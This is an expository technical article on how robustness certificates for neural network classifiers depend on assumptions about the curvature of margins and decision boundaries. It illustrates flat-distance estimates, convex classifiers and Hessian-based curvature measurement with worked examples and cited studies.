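# Curvature assumptions in geometric robustness certification of neural networks

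## What a robustness certificate proves and what curvature means

A neural network classifier takes an input as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. In most trained networks, a change to the input too small for a person to see, called an adversarial perturbation, can give a different class the highest score. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of these perturbations to two independent groups. Biggio and colleagues solved a minimisation problem to construct inputs that evaded support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered input an adversarial example.

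A robustness certificate is a proof, for one network and one input, that no change to the input smaller than a stated size alters the answer. Geometric methods find that size from the distance between the input and the nearest point where the answer changes. Evaluating the network at the input gives its scores and their slopes only at that point, so these methods have to assume or bound the curvature, which is how much the slopes change further out. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) uses "geometric robustness" in a different sense, to mean the robustness of image classifiers to rotation, scaling, shearing and translation.

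### Margin, boundary and certified radius

Write x for the input and δ for the change made to it. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is its ordinary Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. All points within a distance ε of x form the l2 ball of radius ε. (Other norms give balls of other shapes. The l∞ norm, for instance, records only the largest change to any single pixel.)

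The margin function f is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. It is positive where the correct class scores higher and zero on the decision boundary between the two. A network with ten classes has nine such margins at each input, and the input keeps its label as long as all nine stay positive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general condition for a certificate: if the minimum of every margin over the ball is positive, every point in the ball is classified correctly.

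The true distance from x to the boundary is the length of the shortest δ for which some margin f(x + δ) reaches zero. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on this distance. The bound is sound if it never exceeds the true distance, and tight if it comes close. Certification uses a lower bound because the distance itself is hard to compute. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) consider exact distances effectively intractable for networks with smooth activations, because these networks lack the piecewise structure that exact solvers exploit.

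A certificate proves that a network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that misclassifies x with high confidence can be certified to stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and certifies at the chosen radius. A network can also be easy to certify without being robust. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because the distance to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but that distance may be tiny. Conversely, a heavily trained deep network may be hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it.

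### Certificates, attacks and estimates

An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the class. If it finds one of length 0.8, the true distance to the decision boundary is at most 0.8. If it finds none, that proves nothing about the distance, because a better search might succeed. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the distance, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an input has a certified radius of 0.5 and a successful attack at 0.8, the true distance is between 0.5 and 0.8. Entesari and colleagues derive both bounds from one limit on curvature. Their "attack certificate" is a length at which some perturbation provably changes the class.

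The same bracketing works for a whole test set. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) treats the share of inputs that a verifier can prove robust as a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the share that survives a strong attack as an upper bound. If an attack succeeds on 30% of the inputs, at most 70% can be robust.

An estimate may be above or below the true value. The flat distance, which is the margin divided by the norm of its gradient, is an estimate unless something is known about curvature. A curvature value measured at a few sample points is also an estimate. Singla and Feizi (2020) make this distinction in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* when comparing their training method with earlier ones. The earlier methods penalised an estimate of curvature at the inputs and gained empirical robustness, while theirs penalises a proven bound and gains certified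 robustness. If a calculation uses any estimated quantity, its result is an estimate rather than a certificate.

### Slope and curvature in one dimension and in many

Take a margin that depends on a single number t:

f(t) = tanh(t), at the input t = 2.

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape and crosses zero at t = 0, so the true distance from the input t = 2 to the boundary is exactly 2. At t = 2 the margin is 0.964, the first derivative (the slope) is 0.071 and the second derivative (the rate at which the slope changes) is −0.136. The curve is almost level at the input and steepens toward the boundary, where its slope is 1. Entesari and colleagues use this function at this point to illustrate limits on slope. It is a good test case because the true distance is known. A method that returns more than 2 is unsound here, and one that returns much less is loose.

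This example can arise in ordinary classifiers, which usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For two classes with scores a and b, the difference between the two probabilities equals tanh((a − b)/2). A linear two-class network therefore has a tanh-shaped margin when the margin is defined as the difference between its probabilities.

When f has many inputs, the gradient ∇f replaces the slope. It lists the slopes of f along each input coordinate. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its norm is the slope in that direction. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, replaces f″. For any direction v of length 1, vᵀHv is the ordinary second derivative of f along the straight line through x in that direction. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of H are the largest and smallest values vᵀHv can take. Function curvature is the largest eigenvalue in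 absolute value.

Near x, gradient and Hessian together give the familiar Taylor approximation

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

A linear approximation of the margin cannot certify robustness without a bound on its error. A curvature bound K, which is a proven upper limit on the margin's curvature, ensures that the margin under a perturbation δ differs from its linear approximation by at most ½K‖δ‖². A global K holds for all inputs, while a local K holds only near one input and can be much smaller.

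A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the function can change: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of points. For a differentiable function, the smallest such L is its steepest slope, and K is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient. For tanh, the global values are L = 1, reached at t = 0, and K ≈ 0.770, reached near t = 0.66. Both are far above the slope and curvature at t = 2.

### Function curvature and boundary curvature

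The word "curvature" also describes the decision boundary, which is a surface in input space and bends in its own right. For a curve, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, explain curvature by the circle that fits the curve most closely at a point: if its radius is R, the curvature is 1/R. A boundary in many dimensions has one such number for every direction along it. To find it at a boundary point z, one slices the boundary with the plane that contains the gradient and a tangent direction v. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, give the curvature of the slice as

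κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇f(z)‖).

The formula follows from moving along the slice at unit speed. Since f stays at zero, its second derivative along the path is also zero. This derivative is the sum of vᵀHv, which measures how the function bends, and the gradient times the sideways acceleration needed to stay on the boundary. The two terms must cancel, so the acceleration, which at unit speed is the curvature, has size |vᵀHv| / ‖∇f‖.

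With this sign convention, κ is positive when the wrong region bulges towards the input and negative when the boundary wraps around the input. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) use the opposite sign in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They also note that if the boundary wraps around the input at the nearest boundary point, its radius of curvature there must exceed its distance from the input, since otherwise another boundary point would be nearer.

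Papers disagree about how to compute all these curvatures at once. Poole and colleagues remove the gradient direction from the Hessian with the matrix P = I − nnᵀ, where n is the gradient divided by its length, and take the eigenvalues of PHP/‖∇f‖. Paiton and colleagues tested this on spheres of radius r, whose curvature is 1/r in every direction, and report that it fails, with an average error of 5.0 for radius 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.01 for radius 10 in ten. But every error they list for it equals 1/(dr), where d is the number of dimensions. That is exactly the error produced by d − 1 correct values and one extra zero, which belongs to the gradient direction and is not a curvature of the boundary. The formula is correct once that zero is removed. Fawzi and colleagues print a variant that does not divide the gradient by its length, and this one does give wrong curvatures. Its average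 error on the ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10 was about 150,000, where the true curvature is 0.1.

The function's curvature and the boundary's curvature are less closely linked than the formula may suggest, because κ depends on the function's curvature only in directions along the boundary. In the plane, the tanh margin f(x₁, x₂) = tanh(x₁) has a flat boundary, the line x₁ = 0. The function still has curvature of up to 0.770, but all of it is perpendicular to the boundary, so κ does not include it. The opposite case is f(x) = R − ‖x‖, the margin of a classifier that is correct inside a ball of radius R. Its boundary is a sphere with curvature of size 1/R, yet the slope is constant along the shortest path outwards, and the margin equals the true distance to the boundary at every point. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to have this property, called signed distance classifiers.

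Doubling all of a network's scores doubles its function curvature but doesn't move the decision boundary. A curvature bound alone is therefore little help in judging which of two networks is more robust. It has to be compared with the margin and the gradient.

The two kinds of curvature matter for different questions. Function curvature, margin and gradient together determine how far the input is from the boundary. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) shows that, for functions that are close to quadratic near the input, smaller Hessian eigenvalues go with greater robustness, all else being equal. It also warns that small gradients can make gradient-based attacks fail while the network remains vulnerable. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a lower bound on the distance that depends on the norm of the margin's Hessian near the input.

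For a given distance to the decision boundary, the boundary's curvature determines the shape of the safe region, and this shape matters for random noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove in *Robustness of classifiers* that when the boundary is flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case one to change the classification, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55. The result holds on a curved boundary only if the curvature is small compared with 1/(d × the worst-case distance). For worst-case perturbations, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) state in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that an input's vulnerability depends on its distance to the boundary and not on the boundary's shape, although in trained networks the curved directions tend to be the vulnerable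 ones.

Papers do not always distinguish these quantities. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) explicitly uses the Hessian of the function in place of boundary curvature, to save the computation that the projection requires. Others report the Hessian of the training loss, which is a third quantity. The usual cross-entropy loss of a linear two-class network, log(1 + e^(−f)), is curved even though f is not.

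### The forms a curvature assumption takes

Singla and Feizi describe a function's curvature by a lower limit m and an upper limit M on the eigenvalues of its Hessian. Several of the assumptions in use are special cases. Setting both limits to zero means the function has no curvature, and setting only m to zero makes it convex, so it never falls below its tangent planes.

| Assumption | What it requires | Where it holds |
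|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | H = 0 at every input | Linear classifiers |
| Zero inside pieces | H = 0 within each linear region; the gradient may jump at the creases between regions | ReLU networks |
| One sign only | No negative eigenvalues (convex), or no positive ones (concave) | Margins with a suitable design, or limited stretches of other margins |
| Bounded in size | All eigenvalues between −K and K | Networks with smooth activations such as tanh, sigmoid or softplus, with K still to compute |
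| Bounded rate of change | The Hessian changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance | Networks whose activations also have a bounded third derivative |
| A flat space of data | Straight-line distance in input space is the distance that matters | Data that do not lie on a curved surface |

The tanh margin fails both zero-curvature assumptions. It is concave for all t > 0, which includes the whole path from the input to the boundary. Its second derivative is at most 0.770 in absolute value and changes at a rate of at most 2.

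Different assumptions require different checks. One can see from a network's design whether it is linear or built from ReLU units. Bounding the Hessian, or its rate of change, requires a calculation over all the layers, and a loose calculation gives a valid but useless K. The distinction between ReLU and smooth networks also depends on scale, since Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that smooth functions approximate ReLU networks well at scales coarser than the linear regions. This approximation helps describe a ReLU network, but a certificate also needs a bound on the approximation error. Inspecting the network cannot confirm the assumption about the data. If realistic inputs lie on a curved surface inside the input space, the shortest realistic path to the boundary may be longer than the straight line, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list distances along such a surface among the alternatives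 to the usual norms.

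## Treating the network as flat: the distance this gives and when it is safe

The simplest assumption about curvature is that there is none. Without its Hessian term, the Taylor approximation of the margin is a plane:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

This plane has height f(x) at the input. It falls fastest in the direction opposite to the gradient, by ‖∇f(x)‖ per unit of distance, so it reaches zero at a distance of

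f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

The flat distance is the length of the perturbation δ = −f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖². For a linear classifier, the linear approximation of the margin f is exact, so the flat distance is the true distance. For any other network, it may be too large or too small, and a certificate is valid only if it does not overestimate the true distance.

### Norms, rival classes and cost

If some other norm measures the perturbation, the norm of the gradient has to change with it. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derive the distance to a plane for every lp norm:

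flat distance in lp = f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The lq norm is called the dual of the lp norm. For l∞ perturbations, the margin is divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and for l1 perturbations, by the largest absolute entry. If the margin is 1 and the gradient has 3,072 entries of 0.01 each, the flat distance to the same plane is 1.8 in the l2 norm, 0.033 in l∞ and 100 in l1.

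With several rival classes, each rival has its own flat distance, and the input's flat distance is the smallest of these. The smallest may not belong to the runner-up. A rival that trails by 1 with a gradient norm of 0.5 is 2 units away, while a rival that trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 4 is only 0.5 away. Computing the distances takes one forward pass to get the scores, which all the rivals can share, and at most one backward pass per rival to get a gradient.

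Researchers first used this formula to attack networks. *DeepFool* (2015), by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, replaces each margin with its tangent plane at the current point, steps to the nearest place where one of the planes reaches zero, and repeats until the class changes. This usually takes about three steps, as Brau, Rossolini and colleagues note in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), and K steps with C classes require 2CK forward and backward passes. Repetition corrects part of the first step's error. But the method stops once it crosses the boundary, which may not be at the nearest point, so its result is an upper bound on the true distance. Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also projects onto a plane, but keeps every pixel within its permitted range while doing so.

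Jacobian regularization uses the formula in training by penalizing the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of all the scores' gradients, because a smaller gradient at the same margin gives a larger flat distance. In an ordinary network, this raises only an estimate of the true distance, because the penalty can be low when gradients are small around the training inputs but large further out.

### How the estimate fails on a flat boundary

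The tanh margin has that shape. At t = 2 the margin is 0.964 and the slope is 0.0707, so the flat distance is about 13.6, while the true distance is 2. A certificate with radius 13.6 would be false. *DeepFool* would step from 2 to −11.6 and stop there because the class had changed. The attack would be valid but almost seven times longer than necessary.

For this margin, the flat distance at t is sinh(2t)/2. At t = 0.1 it is 0.1007, an error of less than 1%. At t = 0.5 it is 0.59, at t = 1 it is 1.81, and at t = 3 it is 101. The estimate is good close to the boundary, but its error grows exponentially further away. It is always too large because the margin is concave between the input and the boundary, so it lies below its tangent line at the input. If a margin is convex over that stretch, the flat distance is too small.

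This failure comes from the function's curvature along the gradient, not from the shape of the boundary. The two-dimensional margin tanh(x₁) has a straight line as its boundary, and it gives the same flat distance of 13.6 at x₁ = 2.

The softmax is one avoidable source of such curvature. In a linear two-class network, it alone gives the margin its tanh shape. In the example, the margin between the scores before the softmax is 4 and its slope is 2, which gives the correct distance of 2. Doubling all the scores leaves this distance at 2 but raises the distance computed from probabilities from 13.6 to about 373. Anyone who computes a flat distance should therefore use the scores, which removes the curvature the softmax adds but not the network's own.

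### Flat boundaries in theorems about noise

Several well-known theorems assume a flat or nearly flat boundary. They concern random noise or a single perturbation shared by many images, and readers can easily mistake them for guarantees about a particular network.

Fawzi and colleagues define curvature over the whole boundary for their 2016 theorem on random noise. At each boundary point, they take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on that side. The smallest radius among all these balls is q, and the curvature is κ = 1/q. A plane has κ = 0, and a set of well-separated spheres of radius R has κ = 1/R. The local formula based on the Hessian can give a different value. For example, two parallel planes a distance w apart have zero local curvature everywhere, but the largest ball that fits between them has radius w/2, so κ = 2/w.

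The theorem compares the true distance D with D_S, the distance when the perturbation must lie in a random subspace of dimension m. A single random direction is the case m = 1. If

κ ≤ 0.2 m / (ζ₂ d D),

then, with high probability over the choice of subspace,

0.875 √(ζ₁ d/m) ≤ D_S / D ≤ 1.45 √(ζ₂ d/m).

The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on m and on the accepted failure probability, and they are close to 1 when m is large. At the setting the paper plots (δ = 0.05, where the theorem holds with probability at least 80%), the formulas give ζ₁ ≈ 0.1 and ζ₂ ≈ 1,087 for a single direction (m = 1). For an image of 3,072 numbers, the condition then requires every inscribed ball to have a radius at least 17 million times the distance to the boundary. For a subspace of dimension 300, the requirement falls to about 64 times that distance.

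Real networks follow the √(d/m) rule much more closely than these constants suggest. Fawzi and colleagues tested four image classifiers on 1,000 images each. The average ratio of measured to predicted distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces with as few as a hundredth of the input's dimensions. They did not compute κ, which they describe as difficult to approximate in high dimensions. Instead, they looked at two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which were nearly flat except where the regions of three classes meet. These results are evidence about typical directions, and measured curvature is itself limited evidence.

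Franceschi and colleagues replaced the global condition with a local one, the Locally Approximately Flat model, which has two parameters, γ and η. Let x* be the boundary point nearest to the input, at distance D. The model uses two planes parallel to the tangent plane at x*, one shifted towards the input by γD and the other away from it by γD. Within distance η of the input, every point on the input's side of the first plane must have the input's class, and every point beyond the second plane must have a different class. Between the planes the boundary may have any shape, including the creases of a ReLU network. If γ = 0, the boundary is exactly flat within distance η of the input, and if η is also infinite, the whole boundary is a plane.

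Under this model they bound the amount of noise that changes the class with a given small probability. For noise drawn uniformly from an l2 ball, this is √d times D, up to constants and a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. When γ = 0, the result is the same as for a linear classifier. For other lp norms, d^(1/p)‖∇f(x*)‖_q / ‖∇f(x*)‖₂ replaces √d, and a companion theorem covers Gaussian noise whose entries may be correlated. The predictions matched measurements on VGG-19, a deep image classifier, for 200 ImageNet photographs, and correctly implied that most images would keep their class when stored with as few as 3 bits. For VGG-19, however, D was itself an estimate from *DeepFool*.

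Neither theorem can certify a network, because both take D as given, and D is the quantity a certificate has to bound. The second also requires η to be at least as large as the noise it describes, roughly √d times D. Confirming its assumption would mean proving the class of almost every point in a ball far larger than the one a certificate covers, and anyone who could do that would already have the certificate.

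*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) also uses a flat model, to study single changes that alter the class of most images. It assumes that near each image x, a step v that goes far enough along the boundary's normal changes the class at either x + v or x − v. It scales all distances to the boundary to 1 and assumes that the normals for different images lie close to a common subspace of dimension m. Then some v of length at most √(em) / (s(1 − ξ)) changes the class at x + v or x − v for all but a share s of the images, where ξ measures how far the normals stray from the subspace. A linear classifier with ten classes has m = 9 and ξ = 0, so a perturbation 9.9 times as long as the distance to the boundary is enough for half the images.

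This theorem proves that a harmful perturbation exists, so it gives an upper bound on robustness. It only partly explains the behavior of deep networks. Their boundary normals span more dimensions than a linear classifier's, which makes the bound large, but the universal perturbations that succeed in practice are small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this difference to curvature. In their account, many images share directions in which the boundary curves toward the input, so a smaller perturbation crosses it than if it were flat.

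### Limits on the error near the boundary

The flat distance of the tanh margin was accurate close to the boundary, and Brau and colleagues prove a related theorem. They keep the direction of the gradient but drop the assumption that the margin falls at a constant rate. Starting from x, they search in the direction opposite to the gradient for the first point where the margin is zero, and call the distance to that point t. For the tanh margin, t is exactly 2. In higher dimensions, t can still exceed the distance to the boundary, because the gradient at x may not point directly away from the nearest boundary point.

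For inputs close enough to the boundary, they prove that

t / ρ < true distance ≤ t,

where ρ is a number between √2 and 2. The margin must be smooth, its gradient must not vanish on the boundary, and the boundary must lie in a bounded region. "Close enough" means closer than a radius σ, for which they derive a lower bound. The bound is largest at ρ ≈ 1.461, where it comes to

σ ≥ 0.135 × (smallest gradient norm) / (largest function curvature),

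with both quantities taken over a zone around the boundary. Within this zone every point must have a single nearest boundary point and a non-zero gradient. In a linear classifier the curvature is zero, σ is infinite and the gradient direction is exactly right.

If σ were known, the result could certify inputs. Since the true distance is at most t, any input with t < σ qualifies, and t/1.461 is then a sound radius. But finding σ requires a proven minimum of the gradient and a proven maximum of the curvature over the whole zone. A curvature bound can be used to bracket the true distance more directly, as described in the section on certificates that use one. ReLU networks are also a problem because they are not smooth. Brau and colleagues treat the network as a rounded version of some smooth function, which is a reasonable model but leaves a gap in a proof about the actual network. The search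 must also find the first crossing, which neither of their two search methods guarantees in general.

In the experiments, σ was estimated from data as the smallest distance at which a test image violated the inequality. The experiments compared the search with *DeepFool* and with a slow optimisation that served as ground truth. The table gives average distances on four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB).

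| Dataset | Slow optimisation | *DeepFool* | Search along the gradient | Estimated σ at ρ ≈ 1.461 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.33 | 1.71 | 1.65 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.13 |
| GTSRB | 2.62 | 3.14 | 3.67 | 0.58 |

*DeepFool* overshot by 20% to 47% on average, and the search along the gradient did worse on three of the four datasets. The estimated σ is well below the average distance on all four, so the inequality applies only to the inputs nearest the boundary. Brau and colleagues then ran four attacks, each limited to length t/1.461. On MNIST and GTSRB, no attack succeeded on an image within the estimated σ. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a few attacks did, so the estimate of σ was too large there, and a radius that depends on σ is also only an estimate.

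### Convex margins, for which the flat distance is a proof

A convex function never falls below its tangent planes. For a convex margin, therefore,

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ ≥ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖ ‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side is positive for every δ shorter than the flat distance. The flat distance is then sound, and the proof needs no limit on the size of the curvature, only its sign. Curvature makes the result looser. The margin t² − 1 at t = 3 has value 8 and slope 6, so the flat distance is 1.33, and the true distance is 2.

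Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues build classifiers based on this fact in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023). Their network applies a simple fixed function φ, the feature map, to the input, then applies a trained convex function g to the result. It chooses class 1 if g(φ(x)) is positive and class 2 otherwise.

The function g is a ReLU network in which all weights between hidden layers and into the output are non-negative. Weights in the first layer, and in any connections that carry the input directly to later layers, may have either sign. ReLU is convex and never decreases, and sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex, so g is convex for any weights that satisfy these sign constraints. One can check the assumption from the signs of the weights and of the scale factors in any normalisation layers, without measuring curvature.

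With no feature map, the region assigned to class 2 is always a convex set, which limits what the classifier can represent. For CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues use φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour of the dataset. The composition g(φ(x)) is generally not convex in x, so the ordinary flat distance of the whole network would prove nothing. The certificate instead takes the flat distance in feature space, where g is convex, and divides it by the Lipschitz constant of φ:

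certified radius = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) ‖∇g(φ(x))‖).

An input change smaller than this moves the features by less than their flat distance. For this φ, the constant is at most √2 in the l2 norm, 2 in l1 and 1 in l∞. The gradient is measured in the dual norm, as before. At a crease of g, where the gradient is not unique, we can use any subgradient, which is the slope of a plane that touches g at that point and never rises above it.

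The certificate protects only class 1. For an input in class 2, the margin is −g, which is concave and lies below its tangent planes. Without a feature map, the flat distance is therefore an upper bound on the true distance, as it was for tanh. With more than two classes, each margin is a difference between two scores, and the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that protecting one class is enough in many applications, such as spam filtering, where attackers disguise spam as legitimate email but nobody tries to have legitimate email blocked. They also outline extensions to several classes, with a small demonstration on malware.

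Raising a threshold added to g enlarges every certified radius in class 1 but lowers the accuracy on class 2, until the classifier assigns everything to class 1 with an infinite radius. A certified radius for such a network therefore means little without the accuracy on the unprotected class. Pfrommer and colleagues set the threshold in their comparisons so that both classes have equal accuracy.

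Certifying an input takes one forward and one backward pass, which took 1.6 to 3 milliseconds in the reported tests. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input, took between 2 seconds and nearly 2 minutes. The verifier α,β-CROWN took 6 to 9 seconds to check a single radius, even on a deliberately small network.

The certified radii compared best with those of other methods in the l1 norm, where they equalled or exceeded all competitors on four two-class tasks. On images of malware files they were about a hundred times larger than those from smoothing. Much of this advantage comes from the dual norm, because the l1 certificate divides by the largest gradient entry, which tends to shrink as the number of pixels grows. In l2 the radii were generally slightly smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing. In l∞ they were comparable to those from smoothing and α,β-CROWN,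 but a network designed for that norm did much better on the two simpler image tasks.

An l1 radius of r means that changing up to r bytes of a malware file cannot hide it. Pfrommer and colleagues call this mainly illustrative, since reordering a few unrelated instructions can change many bytes. The task was also to distinguish one malware family from 24 others, not malware from harmless files.

The main drawback of convexity is lower accuracy. On digits and malware, the networks were highly accurate without any feature map. On CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, without a feature map or data augmentation, the network that protected cats reached 73.4% accuracy on its training data and 57.3% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. The network that protected dogs reached 77.2% and 63.9%. The feature map raised accuracy but generally reduced the radii, because each radius is divided by the map's Lipschitz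 constant. Jacobian regularization increased the radii but lowered accuracy somewhat. Here the penalty increases a proven radius, since g cannot be level at the input and then drop steeply.

Convexity itself does not force the training accuracy to be this low. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reconstruct each cat image in the training set as a weighted average of all the dog images, and each dog image from the cats, and failed every time. Some convex ReLU network therefore separates the two sets perfectly. Training did not produce such a network, and they posed how to find one as an open problem.

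## Measuring curvature, and why a measurement is not a proof

For a network that is neither linear nor convex by design, the flat distance may be too large, and curvature determines by how much. One precaution is to measure the trained network's curvature and trust the flat distance only if the curvature is small. Although this can reveal a false assumption, it cannot prove that the curvature is small everywhere, because the measurement covers only the points and directions chosen for the test.

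### How to measure curvature

The margin's Hessian for a small colour image is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, it has about 23 billion entries. Finding the largest eigenvalue doesn't require the whole matrix, only its product with chosen directions. The Hessian-vector product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along v, and software computes it by differentiating the single number ∇f(x)·v. *Taming Curvature* (2026), which applies the method to a network's weights, reports that each product takes roughly as much computation as two backward passes.

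Power iteration uses these products to estimate an eigenvalue. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches v most along the direction with the largest absolute eigenvalue, so v turns towards that direction and ‖Hv‖ approaches the function curvature at x. A random start is almost perpendicular to that direction, with an alignment of about 1/√d, or 0.018 for 3,072 inputs. The leading direction outweighs the rest after six steps if all the other eigenvalues are half as large, but only after about 38 if they are 10% smaller. Since ‖Hv‖ never exceeds the function curvature, stopping early gives an underestimate. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) uses a related procedure, Lanczos iteration, to find several leading eigenvalues of the Hessian of a loss with respect to images of 3,072 numbers.

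Measuring boundary curvature starts with finding a boundary point z, for example by running an attack and then bisecting the line between the original and the altered image. The shape operator describes how the boundary bends at z: it is the linear map that gives the rate at which the boundary's normal turns as one moves along the surface. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. Paiton and colleagues restrict this operator to a subspace spanned by a few directions of interest. In practice, one removes the gradient component from each direction, turns the results into perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_m and computes the m × m matrix with entries

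vᵢᵀHvⱼ / ‖∇f(z)‖.

This takes m Hessian-vector products. The eigenvalues of the small matrix lie between the smallest and largest principal curvatures at z, so they can understate the most extreme curvature there but never overstate it.

Paiton and colleagues solve for one input coordinate as a function of the others, but the Hessian they print for that function has an index error that makes it asymmetric. This affects anyone who reimplements the method from the paper, unless they first rotate the coordinates so that the last axis points along the gradient. The paper does suggest a rotation, but for numerical stability. Its test on spheres could not have revealed the error, because the derivatives it affects are zero on a sphere.

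### ReLU networks and replacement activations

On a ReLU network, all these procedures return zero, because a sampled point almost never lies on a crease. Take the margin

f(t) = 1 − 0.1t − 10 max(0, t − 1)

at the input t = 0. Its value is 1 and its slope is −0.1, so the flat distance is 10. At t = 1 the slope changes to −10.1, and the margin reaches zero at about t = 1.09. The second derivative is zero at the input and at practically any other point one might sample, yet the flat distance is nine times too large.

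The missing curvature is at the creases, where the slope jumps. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extends the Hessian to ReLU networks in a form that is defined only inside an integral. In the example, this extended Hessian would be a spike at t = 1 with area −10, equal to the jump in slope. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) makes the same point about steps in a network's weights, where units that switch on or off during the step add curvature that the ordinary Hessian omits.

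One workaround is to compare gradients a finite distance h apart, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did, according to Paiton and colleagues. The estimated second derivative then depends on h. In the example, starting from t = 0, it is 0 for h = 0.5, −9.1 for h = 1.1 and −5 for h = 2.

Another is to replace ReLU with softplus, log(1 + e^(αx))/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) does this only during the measurement, keeps the trained weights, and warns that predictions may shift slightly. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) also makes the replacement after training and cites a proof that it changes the outputs very little. But the measured curvature depends largely on α. Yu, Su and Zhu note in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) that the second derivative of softplus peaks at α/4. In the example,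 the curvature at the crease would be 25 for α = 10 and 250 for α = 100. At the input, one unit away, it would be only 0.005 for α = 10 and practically zero for α = 100, so the crease becomes harder to detect from the input as softplus gets closer to ReLU.

A small α has the opposite drawback, because the smoothed network is then a different function from the ReLU network. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) shows that n softplus functions in a row turn an input of 0 into log(n + 1)/α, where ReLUs would return 0. For ten layers and α = 10, the error is 0.24, which a certificate for the ReLU network would have to allow for.

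Paiton and colleagues avoided the substitution by training networks from scratch with a smoother activation, ELU. ELU's second derivative jumps at zero but its slope does not, so there are no creases for the Hessian to miss. They report that using ELU had little effect on accuracy, with or without an attack.

### What the measurements have found

Their study is the most detailed measurement of boundary curvature so far. It covers two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in a standard version and an adversarially trained one (which also learns from attacked images). For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, they used an optimiser to search for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They measured curvature for the ResNet-50, using 50 of the images and the first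 ten directions for each. They did this in the full input space, in the subspace spanned by these directions and in subspaces spanned by random directions.

Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. Curvature was notably larger in the adversarial subspaces than in the random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, more visibly in the adversarial subspaces. Sampling only random directions would therefore have underestimated both the curvature and the effect of training. The boundary also bent more between an image and its adversarial counterpart than between two test images. A smaller run on the WideResNet, with ten images and eight directions each, gave similar curvature profiles. Paiton and colleagues present the curvatures only as plots, so these comparisons show which curvatures are larger but not by how much.

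At a perturbation length of 0.25, the standard network's accuracy fell from 95% to 1.9% along the direction in which the boundary was nearest, and to 10.5% along the tenth direction. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 91% to 80% along the nearest direction and did not fall along the tenth. A standard network thus has many separate directions in which the boundary is close, and a certificate has to cover all of them.

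Standard networks also tended to have negative mean curvature near the images. This result is hard to interpret because the paper defines curvature towards the input as positive, but its remark about the radius of curvature at the nearest boundary point is consistent only with the opposite sign convention.

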